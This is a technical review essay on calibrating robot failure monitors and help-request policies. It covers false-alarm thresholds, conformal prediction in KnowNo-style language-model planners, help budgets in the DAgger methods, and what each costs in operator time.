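A stricter limit on false alarms raises the threshold, so the monitor takes longer to flag a failing robot. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) measured this effect at 15 calibration levels, with nominal rates of 2% to 90% of successful runs interrupted. They marked the frame in LIBERO-10 runs where each robot first clearly went off course. At the calibration level with the best balanced accuracy, their detector's alarms came, on average, before the failures began.

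That is encouraging, but an engineer cannot pick the best level this way, because doing so requires labelled failures on tasks the robot has not tried yet. Accuracy in this comparison is also calculated over steps, not whole runs. In a harmless run of 500 steps, one false alarm leaves 99.8% of the steps correctly classified but still stops the robot. When a robot strays and then recovers, an alarm during the detour is correct by the step, even though it interrupts a run that would have succeeded.

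Part of the delay comes from how detectors are trained. *SAFE* labels every step of a failed run as failing, including early steps that the robot performed correctly. Ma and colleagues instead labelled individual steps in a small share of the training runs. This raised the step-level AUROC from 0.77 to 0.91 for π0 on new tasks, but brought no improvement for OpenVLA. The detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* looks for the moment of failure without such labels. With OpenVLA on new tasks, its alarms came slightly before the failure began, while those of the SAFE detector that sums its scores came late by 27% of the run's length. Calibration cannot fix a score that is also high during normal behaviour. The threshold must then rise to keep false alarms within the limit, so alarms come later and the detector misses more failures.

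### When conditions change

Calibration runs usually come from a tidy laboratory, but robots work elsewhere. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate no longer holds when successful runs in deployment score differently from those in the laboratory.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this by calibrating a SAFE detector on ordinary simulated scenes and running it on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with changes such as clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. π0 succeeded in 96% of the ordinary training runs and 64% of the LIBERO-Plus runs (1,546 of 2,406).

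The results come as F1 scores, which combine alarm precision with the share of failures caught. Since the detector caught practically all 860 failures, the number of false alarms follows from

F1 = 2 × 860 / (2 × 860 + false alarms)

At a chosen false-alarm rate of 10%, F1 was 0.807, which implies about 411 false alarms in 1,546 good runs, or 27%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table. The last column is for SAFECAST, which adds runs with distracting objects and paraphrased instructions to the detector's training and calibration data.

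| Promised false-alarm rate | Actual rate, ordinary calibration | Actual rate, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20% | about 10% |
| 10% | about 27% | about 13% |
| 20% | about 33% | about 20% |
| 30% | about 40% | about 28% |

Stricter limits are overshot by a larger proportion. SAFECAST removes most of the overshoot, at least when the altered calibration scenes resemble the later ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that this improvement is empirical and does not restore the formal guarantee. Adding more variety, such as coloured tabletops and instructions in the passive voice, generally did worse than the original two kinds of change.

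On a real arm running π0, the ordinary detector instead raised too few alarms. At a promised false-alarm rate of 10%, its F1 score was 0.169, so it caught at most about one failure in six. The calibration set contained just 14 successful runs, which probably made the result worse. Having few false alarms doesn't show that the detector works, because a monitor that rarely raises an alarm will meet almost any limit on false ones.

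The calibrated false-alarm rate is least reliable in out-of-domain conditions, which the monitor is meant to detect and where the robot most needs watching. Engineers can still use the rate as a starting point, but they have to measure it again at each new site, with runs from that site.

### Two hundred runs a day

Researchers often calibrate monitors to a false-alarm rate of 10% or more. If a robot makes 200 runs a day, all of which would have succeeded, a 10% rate means about 20 needless stops, or one every 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The 15–25% limits in the threshold comparison would allow 30 to 50 stops, and the 27% rate that π0 reached under changed conditions would mean about 53. If a reset takes as long as ten successful runs, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed, 20 stops take as long as the whole day's 200 runs.

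A team that will accept one needless stop per day needs a false-alarm limit of 0.5%. This takes at least 199 successful calibration runs, and with exactly 199 the threshold is the highest score in any of them. A single odd run can then raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses most failures.

Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect this burden because it weights failures and successes equally, however rare the failures are. Suppose a robot does 200 runs a day and, on average, one fails. If a lower threshold catches 5 percentage points more of the failures but interrupts 5 percentage points more of the good runs, balanced accuracy stays the same. However, the robot makes about ten more needless stops a day and catches one more failure every 20 days, which may be a good trade if the failures are severe.

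Weighting by the actual frequencies does not solve the problem, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would then be 99.5% accurate.

AUROC has a different limitation because it depends only on how the scores rank the runs. If new lighting adds 2 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold set under the old lighting may now stop almost every run. To plan a shift, engineers need the measured share of good runs interrupted at a stated threshold and the share of failures caught early enough to matter. They can multiply the first share by their own number of runs to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

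## Choosing a success rate and accepting the help rate that follows

Someone who tells a robot to heat their lunch has little use for a false-alarm rate, but they can say how often the robot should end up doing what they meant. KnowNo, the method that Derner adapted as a baseline, starts from that number. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Robots That Ask For Help* for robots that plan with a language model. The user picks a success rate, say 85%, but not the help rate, because the robot asks for help as often as it needs to reach that target.

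### Five options and a cutoff

Suppose there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave". KnowNo deals with it as follows:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles them.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives to each letter from A to E becomes that option's score.
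3. The software drops every option that scores below a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several do, the robot shows them to a person, who picks the correct one or stops the robot if it is missing.

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, which here ranks options' scores where a monitor's calibration ranked whole runs. The researchers collected 400 example scenes with instructions and labelled the correct option in each. For every example they computed a shortfall, which is 1 minus the score of the correct option. With an error level of 15%, the rank to look up is

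k = (400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341

Let q be the 341st smallest shortfall. An option is kept if it scores at least 1 − q, and the correct option in a new scene of the same kind then has at least an 85% chance of being kept.

If q is 0.85, the cutoff is 0.15. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.25, both scores are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one to use. If the metal bowl scored only 0.10, the robot would heat the plastic one without asking. A user who wants 95% success sets q to the 381st shortfall instead. If that is 0.95, the cutoff drops to 0.05, and the robot asks even when the metal bowl scores 0.10.

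As with a monitor's threshold, calibrating on an unlucky set of examples can leave the success rate below the target. Ren and colleagues wanted a success rate of at least 85% for 99 out of 100 possible calibration sets, so they calibrated to a stricter level. With 400 examples, this means using roughly the 357th shortfall, which amounts to aiming for 89%.

The guarantee does not cover whether the robot asks when an instruction is unclear. In one kitchen scene with a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer". The only option left was to put the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person meant, so the robot succeeded without asking. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards top drawers.

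### Tasks of several steps

A robot that sorts three objects makes three decisions, and each depends on the robot's earlier actions. The steps are therefore not exchangeable, so KnowNo treats the whole task as one example, just as a monitor's calibration takes one number from each run. For each calibration task, the software finds the lowest score that the correct option received at any step, then ranks these lowest scores across tasks to set the cutoff. In a new task, the robot applies this cutoff at every step.

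The correct option survives every step exactly when its lowest score clears the cutoff. The 85% therefore covers the whole task, even though the robot sees only one step at a time. (A wrong action may take it into situations that the calibration never covered, but by then the task has failed anyway.)

This protection makes the robot ask for help more often. The cutoff must be low enough to keep the correct option at the step where the model does worst, and the same cutoff applies to the easy steps, where it keeps options that a single-step cutoff would have dropped. Each step also gives the robot another chance to ask. If misses were independent, meeting an 85% target on a ten-step task would require a 98.4% chance of keeping the correct option at each step.

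### Sorting toy food and clearing a kitchen

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. In the first experiment, an arm sorted three toy food items onto two plates to suit a simulated person's likes and dislikes, only some of which the model was given. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away items. The uncalibrated baseline in the table adds options, highest score first, until their scores sum to a chosen level. The researchers tuned that level so that the baseline would plan as well as KnowNo.

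| | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorting**, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, uncalibrated | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| **Kitchen**, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

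KnowNo met its target success rates and asked for help less often than the baseline. It still asked a person for help in nearly every sorting trial, and a quarter of the plans were wrong.

Some of those questions were unavoidable. Help can rescue a task only if the robot asks, so the share of tasks with a question must be at least the success rate with help minus the success rate without it. This minimum is 35% of trials for sorting (76 − 41) and 25% of tasks for the kitchen. The actual rates were more than twice as high. In the kitchen, roughly 25 of the 67 questions per 100 tasks rescued a plan, and most of the others came up in tasks where the model's first choice was already right.

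### Same target, different help rates

When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks and kept the 85% target, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks on which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour answers D and E over A and B, which made its scores less informative. To meet the same target, calibration had to keep more options for each task, so the robot asked a person to choose more often. The user sets the success rate, but the help rate depends on how well the model's scores separate right options from wrong ones.

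*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) shows the same thing across three models, using a planner for teams of robots. The robots choose their actions one after another, each taking the earlier choices into account. The 110 simulated household missions involved 1 to 15 robots, with 28 possible actions per decision. The table gives the share of decisions that needed help from a person.

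| Model | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 25% | 40% |

These rates are per decision, so they look low next to KnowNo's. A mission with three robots and six steps takes 18 decisions, which at the 95% target would mean about 1.5 questions with GPT-3.5 and about seven with Llama 2. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest reduces the number of questions far more than lowering the target by five points.

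The help rate also depends on how the planner divides up the problem. A single model could choose actions for two robots at once from 28 × 28 = 784 combinations. With Llama 3 and a 90% target, this approach needed help in 30% of cases, compared with 8% when the robots chose in turn. An undecided robot can also have the team choose again in a different order before requesting human help. This resolved two of the five undecided missions in which Wang and colleagues tried it. They left the feature off when they measured success rates, so its effect on the guarantee is untested.

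The help rate also depends on the task. KnowNo's tabletop simulations kept the model and the 85% target the same but varied the kind of vagueness in the instructions. The robot asked for help in 18% of tasks when people used odd names for objects ("receptacle" for a bowl). It asked in 69% when they were vague about positions and in 79% when they were vague about numbers, as in "a few blocks", where no language model can tell whether the person wants two or three.

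### Which questions are needless?

A help rate of 70% might be excessive for a robot that receives clear instructions and about right for one that receives vague ones. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, therefore measured two kinds of error separately:

over-ask rate = clear tasks in which the robot asks / all clear tasks

overstep rate = tasks in which the robot is certain but wrong / all tasks in which it is certain

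This standard differs from the one for false alarms, which depends on the outcome. If a robot asks which drawer to use when its first guess would have been right, the question is a false alarm but not an over-ask, because the instruction didn't specify a drawer.

Their method gives the model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity. To create them, the researchers show a language model 400 tasks and the options that a person marked as valid, and it explains in writing why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the software retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model reasons through the new case before it scores the options. Calibration then works as in KnowNo.

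The researchers tested this with GPT-4 on 200 kitchen tasks that included safety hazards. At an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help in 77.5% of tasks and had an over-ask rate of 51.3%. With introspective planning, the help rate fell to 63.0% and the over-ask rate to 6.4%. The overstep rate also fell, from 35.3% to 21.6%.

A third version dropped calibration and had the model name the valid options directly after its reasoning. It succeeded in 96.5% of tasks, against 87.5% for the calibrated version, and never asked for help with an unambiguous task. Its help rate was slightly higher, at 67.5%. In this comparison, the calibrated version's guarantee came with a lower success rate. The direct version guarantees no success rate in advance, and a user who finds 96.5% too low cannot set a higher target.

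Liang and colleagues also tested clear and ambiguous instructions separately, which shows where a better model reduces the number of questions. The table gives the help rates on ordinary kitchen tasks.

| | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 67% | 87% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 37% | 86% |
| Introspective planning without calibration, GPT-4 | 1% | 91% |

The newer model nearly halved the questions about clear instructions and hardly changed the rest. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the percentages from 2023 and 2024 probably overstate how often a current robot would ask needlessly. Those percentages are more reliable for vague instructions, where the robot is missing information that only a person has.

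### Training a model to ask less

Engineers can also train the model with the cutoff in mind. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, did this with Gemma 3, a small model with a billion parameters, on simulated missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the correct action a high probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty when the correct action clears the cutoff and a wrong one does too:

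penalty = score of the strongest wrong action − cutoff

The penalty is almost zero when the correct action falls below the cutoff, so the model learns to be right before it learns to be decisive. The cutoff changes as the model learns, and the software recalculates it at regular intervals.

Before training, the model assigned high confidence to wrong actions so often that all six possible actions remained candidates at every step. The robot therefore asked for help at every step and, with a perfect helper, completed every mission. At a 95% target success rate, ordinary training on 4,000 missions cut the help rate to 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM's penalty cut it further to 9.7%. Most of the reduction therefore came from teaching the model the task.

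The trained model also shows what a higher target costs:

| Target | Successful missions | Steps with a question | Missions with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% | 30% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 50% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% | 62% |

The success rate exceeded every target, by a wide margin at the lower ones. Raising the target by 11 points, from 85% to 96%, produced only two more successful missions per hundred and 54 more missions with an interruption. It seems sensible to measure the actual success rate at a modest target before choosing a stricter one.

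*CommCP* (2026) extends conformal prediction to communication between robots, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) extends it to the translation of instructions into formal specifications. The original rule still performed well with newer models in Derner's comparison.

### Limits on errors and questions together

A user may want an error rate of at most 15% and a help rate of at most 20%. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) introduces RCIP, a method that looks for settings that meet both limits.

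RCIP predicts what the person might intend and plans an action for each possibility. If "vegetables" and "produce" both belong in the same bin, it adds their scores, so the robot asks only when the remaining intentions call for different actions. The method then adjusts the cutoff and the temperature, which makes the model's scores more even or more extreme. The researchers used a grid of 2,000 cutoffs and five temperatures. On 400 calibration cases, they could count how often each combination excludes the correct action and how often it makes the robot ask. A statistical test keeps the combinations for which both true rates are within their limits, with 99% confidence.

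Sometimes no RCIP setting meets both the success limit and the help limit. Lidard and colleagues mapped this for a simulation in which two cars must avoid meeting in the same narrow hallway. As they tightened both limits, fewer settings passed, until none did. Someone then has to give up one of the limits or find a better predictor. More calibration data can help only if a setting meets both limits but 400 cases are too few to prove it. For example, when a model's first choice is right in 60% of tasks, 85% success requires questions in at least 25% of them, so no amount of data will yield a cutoff that achieves this with questions in only 20%.

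In tasks of several steps, a wrong action can take the robot into unfamiliar situations where it asks more questions. RCIP can therefore guarantee only that the rate of questions stays within the error and question limits added together. With limits of 15% on errors and 20% on questions, the robot might ask in up to 35% of tasks. To guarantee 20% overall with the same error limit, engineers would have to calibrate for a 5% limit on questions.

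In the hallway simulation, RCIP asked for help at a rate of 27%, against 58% for KnowNo, with nearly the same success (86% and 87%). With two better predictors of the other car's route, RCIP's help rate fell to 4% and then to zero at the same target. (The 4% probably counts steps, because a car that used that predictor and never asked succeeded in 68% of runs, and asking in only 4% of runs could not have raised that to 87%.) RCIP's advantage over KnowNo was smaller on real robot arms that used a version of GPT-4 to interpret images. It needed help in 87% of trials in one sorting task and 85% in another, against 98% and 93% for KnowNo, all at a target of 75%. Adjusting the cutoff and temperature evidently can't make up for a predictor that is poor at inferring what the person wants.

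### What the promised success rate assumes

These guarantees, like a monitor's false-alarm limit, hold only while new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Checking or restoring that resemblance doesn't take very long. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, so a company could plausibly recalibrate at each site.

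The limited evidence on skipping recalibration is fairly reassuring. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with new objects and instructions. Against a target of 85%, it succeeded in 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. With so few scenes, GPT-3.5's five-point shortfall could be chance. With its old cutoff, CoFineLLM still succeeded in 98.1% of missions in a miniature town with cars and fire hydrants, against a 95% target, although the town's smaller grid may have made the missions easier. Neither test covers a household that gives much vaguer instructions than the people who wrote the calibration examples.

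The guarantee also covers only the plan. KnowNo calibrates the choice among options that the model generated from a text description of the scene. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the description contains only one bowl, and the robot has no reason to ask which one to use. The guarantee also excludes motor errors. In the kitchen, the robot carried out about 86% of its actions correctly, so it completed only 76% of tasks even though 87% of its plans were correct. To complete 85% of tasks with that hardware, about 99% of the plans would have to be correct, and the robot would probably ask for help with almost everything. Better grasping would allow it to reach 85% with fewer help requests.

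The proofs assume that the person always answers, and answers correctly. Ren and colleagues made the same assumption in their experiments and name human error as a limitation. Its effect grows with the help rate. If the helper in the kitchen picked a wrong option in 5% of answers, 67 questions per 100 tasks would lead to about three more failures. The share of correct plans would fall from 87% to about 84%, just below the target. With GPT-3.5, at 86 questions per 100 tasks, the loss would be about four points. Raising the target doesn't solve this, because the same fallible person would have to answer more questions. The untrained Gemma model requested help at every step, so it would be only as reliable as its helper.

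When several options are acceptable, the proof for longer tasks requires the helper to pick the one the model ranked highest. For example, someone who would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite has to choose whichever the model ranked higher.

On a set of safety-critical tasks, Liang and colleagues found that the options that passed KnowNo's cutoff included an unsafe one 64% of the time, even with GPT-4. KnowNo still counts the task as a success if the correct option is also among them, on the assumption that the person will choose it. A helper who has stopped reading the questions carefully might choose an unsafe option, such as the metal bowl.

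## Setting a budget for help requests and deciding where to spend it

A company with one operator on shift can't set a success target and accept whatever help rate results. KnowNo's sorting robot would need a person at the screen almost all the time. The company can instead set a help budget first and derive the threshold from it. The success rate then depends on how well the robot chooses when to ask.

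### From a budget to a threshold

Engineers need only a record of past scores to set the threshold. Suppose they have scores from 10,000 steps, and the robot may ask for help at 1% of steps. They sort the scores and set the threshold so that the highest 100 lie above it. In general, for a help budget α, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of past scores, meaning the value below which a share 1 − α of them lie. As long as new scores resemble the old ones, the robot will ask for help at about 1% of its steps, or about once in a 100-step task.

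Conformal calibration also ranks past scores, but someone first has to record which runs succeeded. A budget is easy to set up because it doesn't need these labels. However, it limits justified and needless requests together and doesn't show how many of each there are.

### The burden of a handover

Each request also costs time that the help rate doesn't show. The person has to put down other work, take control and understand the scene before doing anything useful. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, proposed a formula for this burden. Its more compact form comes from the group's next method, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021):

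burden = number of handovers × (handover delay + intervention length)

The delay covers both taking control and giving it back. Suppose it adds up to 30 seconds per handover, and each action by the person takes one second. If the person performs 20 actions, ten handovers of two actions each take 10 × (30 + 2) = 320 seconds, while two handovers of ten actions each take 2 × (30 + 10) = 80 seconds.

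LazyDAgger reduces the burden by making interventions fewer and longer. It builds on SafeDAgger, in which a classifier predicts whether the robot's next action would differ too much from a person's. SafeDAgger gives the person control when the classifier predicts too large a difference and returns control to the robot when it no longer does. If the prediction hovers around the threshold, control switches back and forth. LazyDAgger returns control only when the measured difference between the person's actions and the robot's proposals falls below a second, lower threshold.

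Hoque and colleagues tested SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger in ten trials each on a real robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. SafeDAgger completed 2 trials, with 53 switches of control (counting both directions) and 34 human actions. LazyDAgger completed 8, with 21 switches and 43 human actions. LazyDAgger thus used 32 fewer switches and nine more actions, which saves human time overall if a switch takes more than 9/32, or 28%, as long as an action. SafeDAgger often failed because it ended the help too early and the robot then ran out of moves.

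### ThriftyDAgger's two tests

ThriftyDAgger adds the budget. Like the other DAgger methods (the name is short for dataset aggregation), it uses the person's corrections as new training data, but it can also run on a robot that has finished learning. It computes two scores at every step:

- **Novelty.** Five copies of the policy, each trained on a different resample of the demonstrations, propose an action. The more their proposals vary, the less familiar the situation.
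- **Risk.** A separate network estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from here, with a slight discount for goals that lie further off. The risk is 1 minus that estimate.

The second score covers familiar but difficult situations, such as lowering a ring over a peg. The robot has seen this moment in every demonstration, so its novelty is low, but a small error is enough to wedge the ring.

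The user chooses a budget α, and the software sets the threshold for each score at that score's (1 − α) quantile over all the states the robot has visited. The robot asks for help if either score passes its threshold. It gets control back only when its proposed action is close to what the person is doing and its risk is below the median of past risks. With a 1% budget, the robot asks for help when its risk is in the top 1% but resumes only once its risk is in the lower half. The software recomputes the thresholds after each run.

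In a simulated ring-and-peg task with α = 1%, novelty triggered handovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both as approximately within the budget, but together they come to 1.94%, almost twice the budget, because each test received the full 1%. The rates of two tests nearly add up when the tests rarely fire at the same moment, which is also why the either-sign rule of Römer and colleagues interrupted so many good runs. Giving each test 0.5% would keep the total within 1% if past scores are a good guide. Engineers could also adjust both thresholds together until the combined rate on past data matches the budget, which leaves less of the budget unused when the tests overlap.

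A budget for handovers also doesn't limit how long they last. During 10,000 steps of training, ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests, and the person stayed in control for an average of 49 steps each time, or 42% of all steps. LazyDAgger made 82 requests averaging 12 steps. The burden formula, which doesn't account for what the help achieves, gives LazyDAgger a lower burden whatever the handover delay. However, after training, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, against 48 for LazyDAgger, so the longer interventions were probably worth the time.

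### Ten people, three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues also tested the methods on people. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring-and-peg task. Between requests they played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs of cards, as a stand-in for work that needs sustained attention. When a chime sounded, they left the game and steered the robot that needed help. Under a fourth method, HG-DAgger, the robots made no requests. Participants had no card game and instead watched all three robots and decided when to step in. Each session lasted 350 steps.

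| | Interventions | Completed tasks | Idle time per robot (steps) | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 25.8 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 37.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 38.4 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |

ThriftyDAgger did best in every column. It and LazyDAgger made similar numbers of requests, but ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks. Participants found SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger the most demanding and frustrating. SafeDAgger kept interrupting the game, often for situations that looked much like the last one, and HG-DAgger required people to track three robots at once.

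SafeDAgger had no way to set a budget, so its threshold came from earlier work and marked about 20% of states as unsafe. Some of its poor performance may be due to that threshold. The smaller differences in the table are also weak evidence because the study had only ten participants.

The 7.9 requests came to about 1% of the steps that the robots took by themselves, but participants were steering a robot in 179 of the 350 steps, just over half, and spent about six of the ten minutes helping. A manager who takes a 1% help rate to mean that an operator will be free 99% of the time will greatly underestimate the workload.

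### When the robot gets better

A fixed help rate doesn't fall as the robot learns. If a robot makes half as many mistakes as last month but the software retunes its threshold to a 1% budget, the robot still asks for help at 1% of steps, and a larger share of those requests is needless. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) criticise ThriftyDAgger for this in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. Their method, AIM, trains a network to predict when an expert would take over. The network's score is high where the robot's action differs from the expert's and falls as the robot learns to match it. AIM also passes high scores back to the preceding steps, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake.

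In a driving simulator, Cai and colleagues gave AIM and ThriftyDAgger the same budget of 2,000 steps with an expert. The car trained with AIM then completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. On a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM triggered help requests only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger also triggered them on clear, straight stretches.

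The criticism of preset rates is only partly convincing, because AIM also sets its threshold at a quantile, the top 5% of past scores. The experts controlled a similar share of all training steps under both methods (24% with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger), so the gain seems to come mostly from a better score for deciding when to ask for help. The experts were also neural networks, so the results don't account for the fatigue people may feel when asked for help repeatedly.

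Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, let the help rate move and hold something else constant. The user picks one of three targets:

- sensitivity, the share of wrong plans about which the robot asks
- specificity, the share of correct plans that the robot carries out without asking
- a minimum success rate for the robot and its helper together

The third resembles KnowNo's target, except that the threshold keeps changing as the robot learns. Once the robot meets the target without help, it asks only random questions.

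To hold any of these targets, the software needs data on how often the robot is right at each level of uncertainty. ASkDAgger collects this data by showing the helper the robot's plan, for example by marking on an image where the robot will pick up a bolt and where it will place it. The helper approves or corrects the plan, which labels it as right or wrong.

### Why ask at random?

If the robot asks for help only when it is uncertain, these labels never cover the plans it is confident about. Its confident mistakes go unrecorded, and the software calculates that it is catching nearly all mistakes. ASkDAgger therefore has the robot also ask at random, with a fixed probability p, however confident it is. A statistical model fitted to the answers estimates how likely each unchecked plan was to fail. The software uses these estimates to fill in the missing labels many times and takes the median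 of the resulting thresholds. It also corrects for the general fall in uncertainty as the robot learns.

Random questions catch some failures too, so the threshold doesn't have to do all the work. If the threshold alone catches a share s of wrong plans, the total is

sensitivity = s + p(1 − s)

With p = 20% and a target of 90%, the threshold needs to catch only 87.5%. But the robot then asks about at least 20% of its correct plans, however good it gets.

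Luijkx and colleagues tested the thresholds most thoroughly on a network that was learning to read handwritten digits. At p = 10%, the measured sensitivity was within one percentage point of the target for targets from 10% to 90%. Without the filled-in labels, a 90% target produced a sensitivity of only 63%. The method also kept sensitivity close to its 90% target in simulated tabletop tasks and on a real robot arm inserting bolts into a model engine.

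Fixing the detection rate instead of the help rate can lead to many unnecessary questions. The reported figures for the digit reader imply that, at a 90% sensitivity target, it asked for help with 44% of the digits it would have read correctly when p was 5%, and 50% when p was 20%. These are averages over all of training, including the early stages when the network had learned very little.

In the bolt task, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 7.0 seconds for showing the robot the correct action. Approval shortens the intervention but not the handover delay, so it helps most when the operator is already at the screen. The timings come from a single 45-minute recording, and Luijkx and colleagues didn't run a study with participants. In the mode that targets a success rate, they also assume that the helper is always right.

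### Asking when help is likely to work

All these methods look for situations in which the robot needs help, but it can also matter whether help would do any good. If a person sends a stuck robot down another dead end, the request is wasted. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, therefore trained a robot to consider both the need for help and its likely benefit. The robot explores unknown terrain, and a remote operator helps by marking points on a map for it to walk to.

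A network was trained on 134 simulated missions, with simulated operators modelled on 27 real ones. It used the robot's recent movements and a map of nearby obstacles to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make if a person stepped in. It learned when to ask for help through rewards and penalties. An alert earned a large reward if an operator helped and the robot then explored new ground, and lost a point if the operator helped but the robot made no progress. If nobody responded, the alert lost a point when the robot freed itself and earned one when it stayed stuck.

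Twenty participants, mostly novices, then each supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The third used the learned policy. Participants also had to check objects the robot detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time.

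| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough count of useful and useless alerts. With the fixed rule, about 8 alerts per session led to progress and 9 didn't. With the learned policy, about 7 did and 4 didn't, so the reduction was mostly in alerts that didn't lead to progress. Workload was significantly lower with the learned policy than in either of the other sessions. Trust didn't differ significantly between the three sessions, and participants rated the alerts from the fixed rule and the learned policy about equally useful. Recovery after an alert was three seconds faster on average with the learned policy, but this could be chance.

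A robot that makes progress after an alert might have done so without help. Jiang and colleagues tested this in simulation by replaying 40 situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

The policy has no fixed budget, but its two predictions could help to spend one. Combined with the error costs from the threshold rule, they suggest ranking possible requests by what each would save:

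expected saving = P(trouble) × extra cost of a miss × P(help works)

Asking for help with a glass is worth 2.7 minutes if there is a 10% chance of trouble, the trouble would add 30 minutes, and the helper succeeds nine times in ten. Asking the same helper about a sponge is worth about half a minute if there is a 60% chance of trouble that would add one minute. Ranking requests by the probability of trouble alone would put the sponge first.

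The last factor carries a danger. If a robot is in serious trouble that nobody can fix remotely, a help request has little value, but carrying on may be the worst option. The robot then needs to stop, whether or not it asks for help.

### When conditions get worse

The biggest problem with a budget for help requests arises when conditions change. Suppose a robot does 200 runs a day and may ask for help in 10 of them (5%). Normally 4 runs a day are heading for trouble and the monitor catches 90% of those, so about six of the 10 requests are false alarms. Then someone installs new lamps, and their glare degrades the camera images. Now 40 runs a day are heading for trouble, which is four times the budget.

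If the engineers leave the threshold alone and it works as well as before, the robot will ask for help about 41 times a day. If they retune it to stay within the budget, the robot will ask 10 times. The last row of the table counts all of those requests as justified, which is a generous assumption.

| | Requests per day | Troubled runs caught | Troubled runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old lamps | 10 | 3.6 of 4 | 0.4 |
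| New lamps, fixed threshold | 41 | 36 of 40 | 4 |
| New lamps, retuned threshold | 10 | 10 of 40 | 30 |

The fixed threshold produces four times as many help requests as the budget allows, and probably more, because false alarms also tend to rise under new conditions, as they did for Rajaprakash and colleagues. An operator with time for ten requests will answer the other 31 late or not at all.

Overspending does at least tell someone that the lamps were a bad idea. With the retuned threshold, the request log looks the same as last week, while missed failures have gone from about one every two or three days to 30 a day. No improvement in the score can prevent this, because once trouble is more frequent than the budget allows,

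share of troubled runs caught ≤ help budget / share of runs in trouble

which is 5% / 20%, or a quarter, in this example. Retuning also changes the implied cost ratio. If the robot now asks only when trouble is at least 90% likely, the team is treating a miss as one-ninth as bad as a needless question, although nobody decided that.

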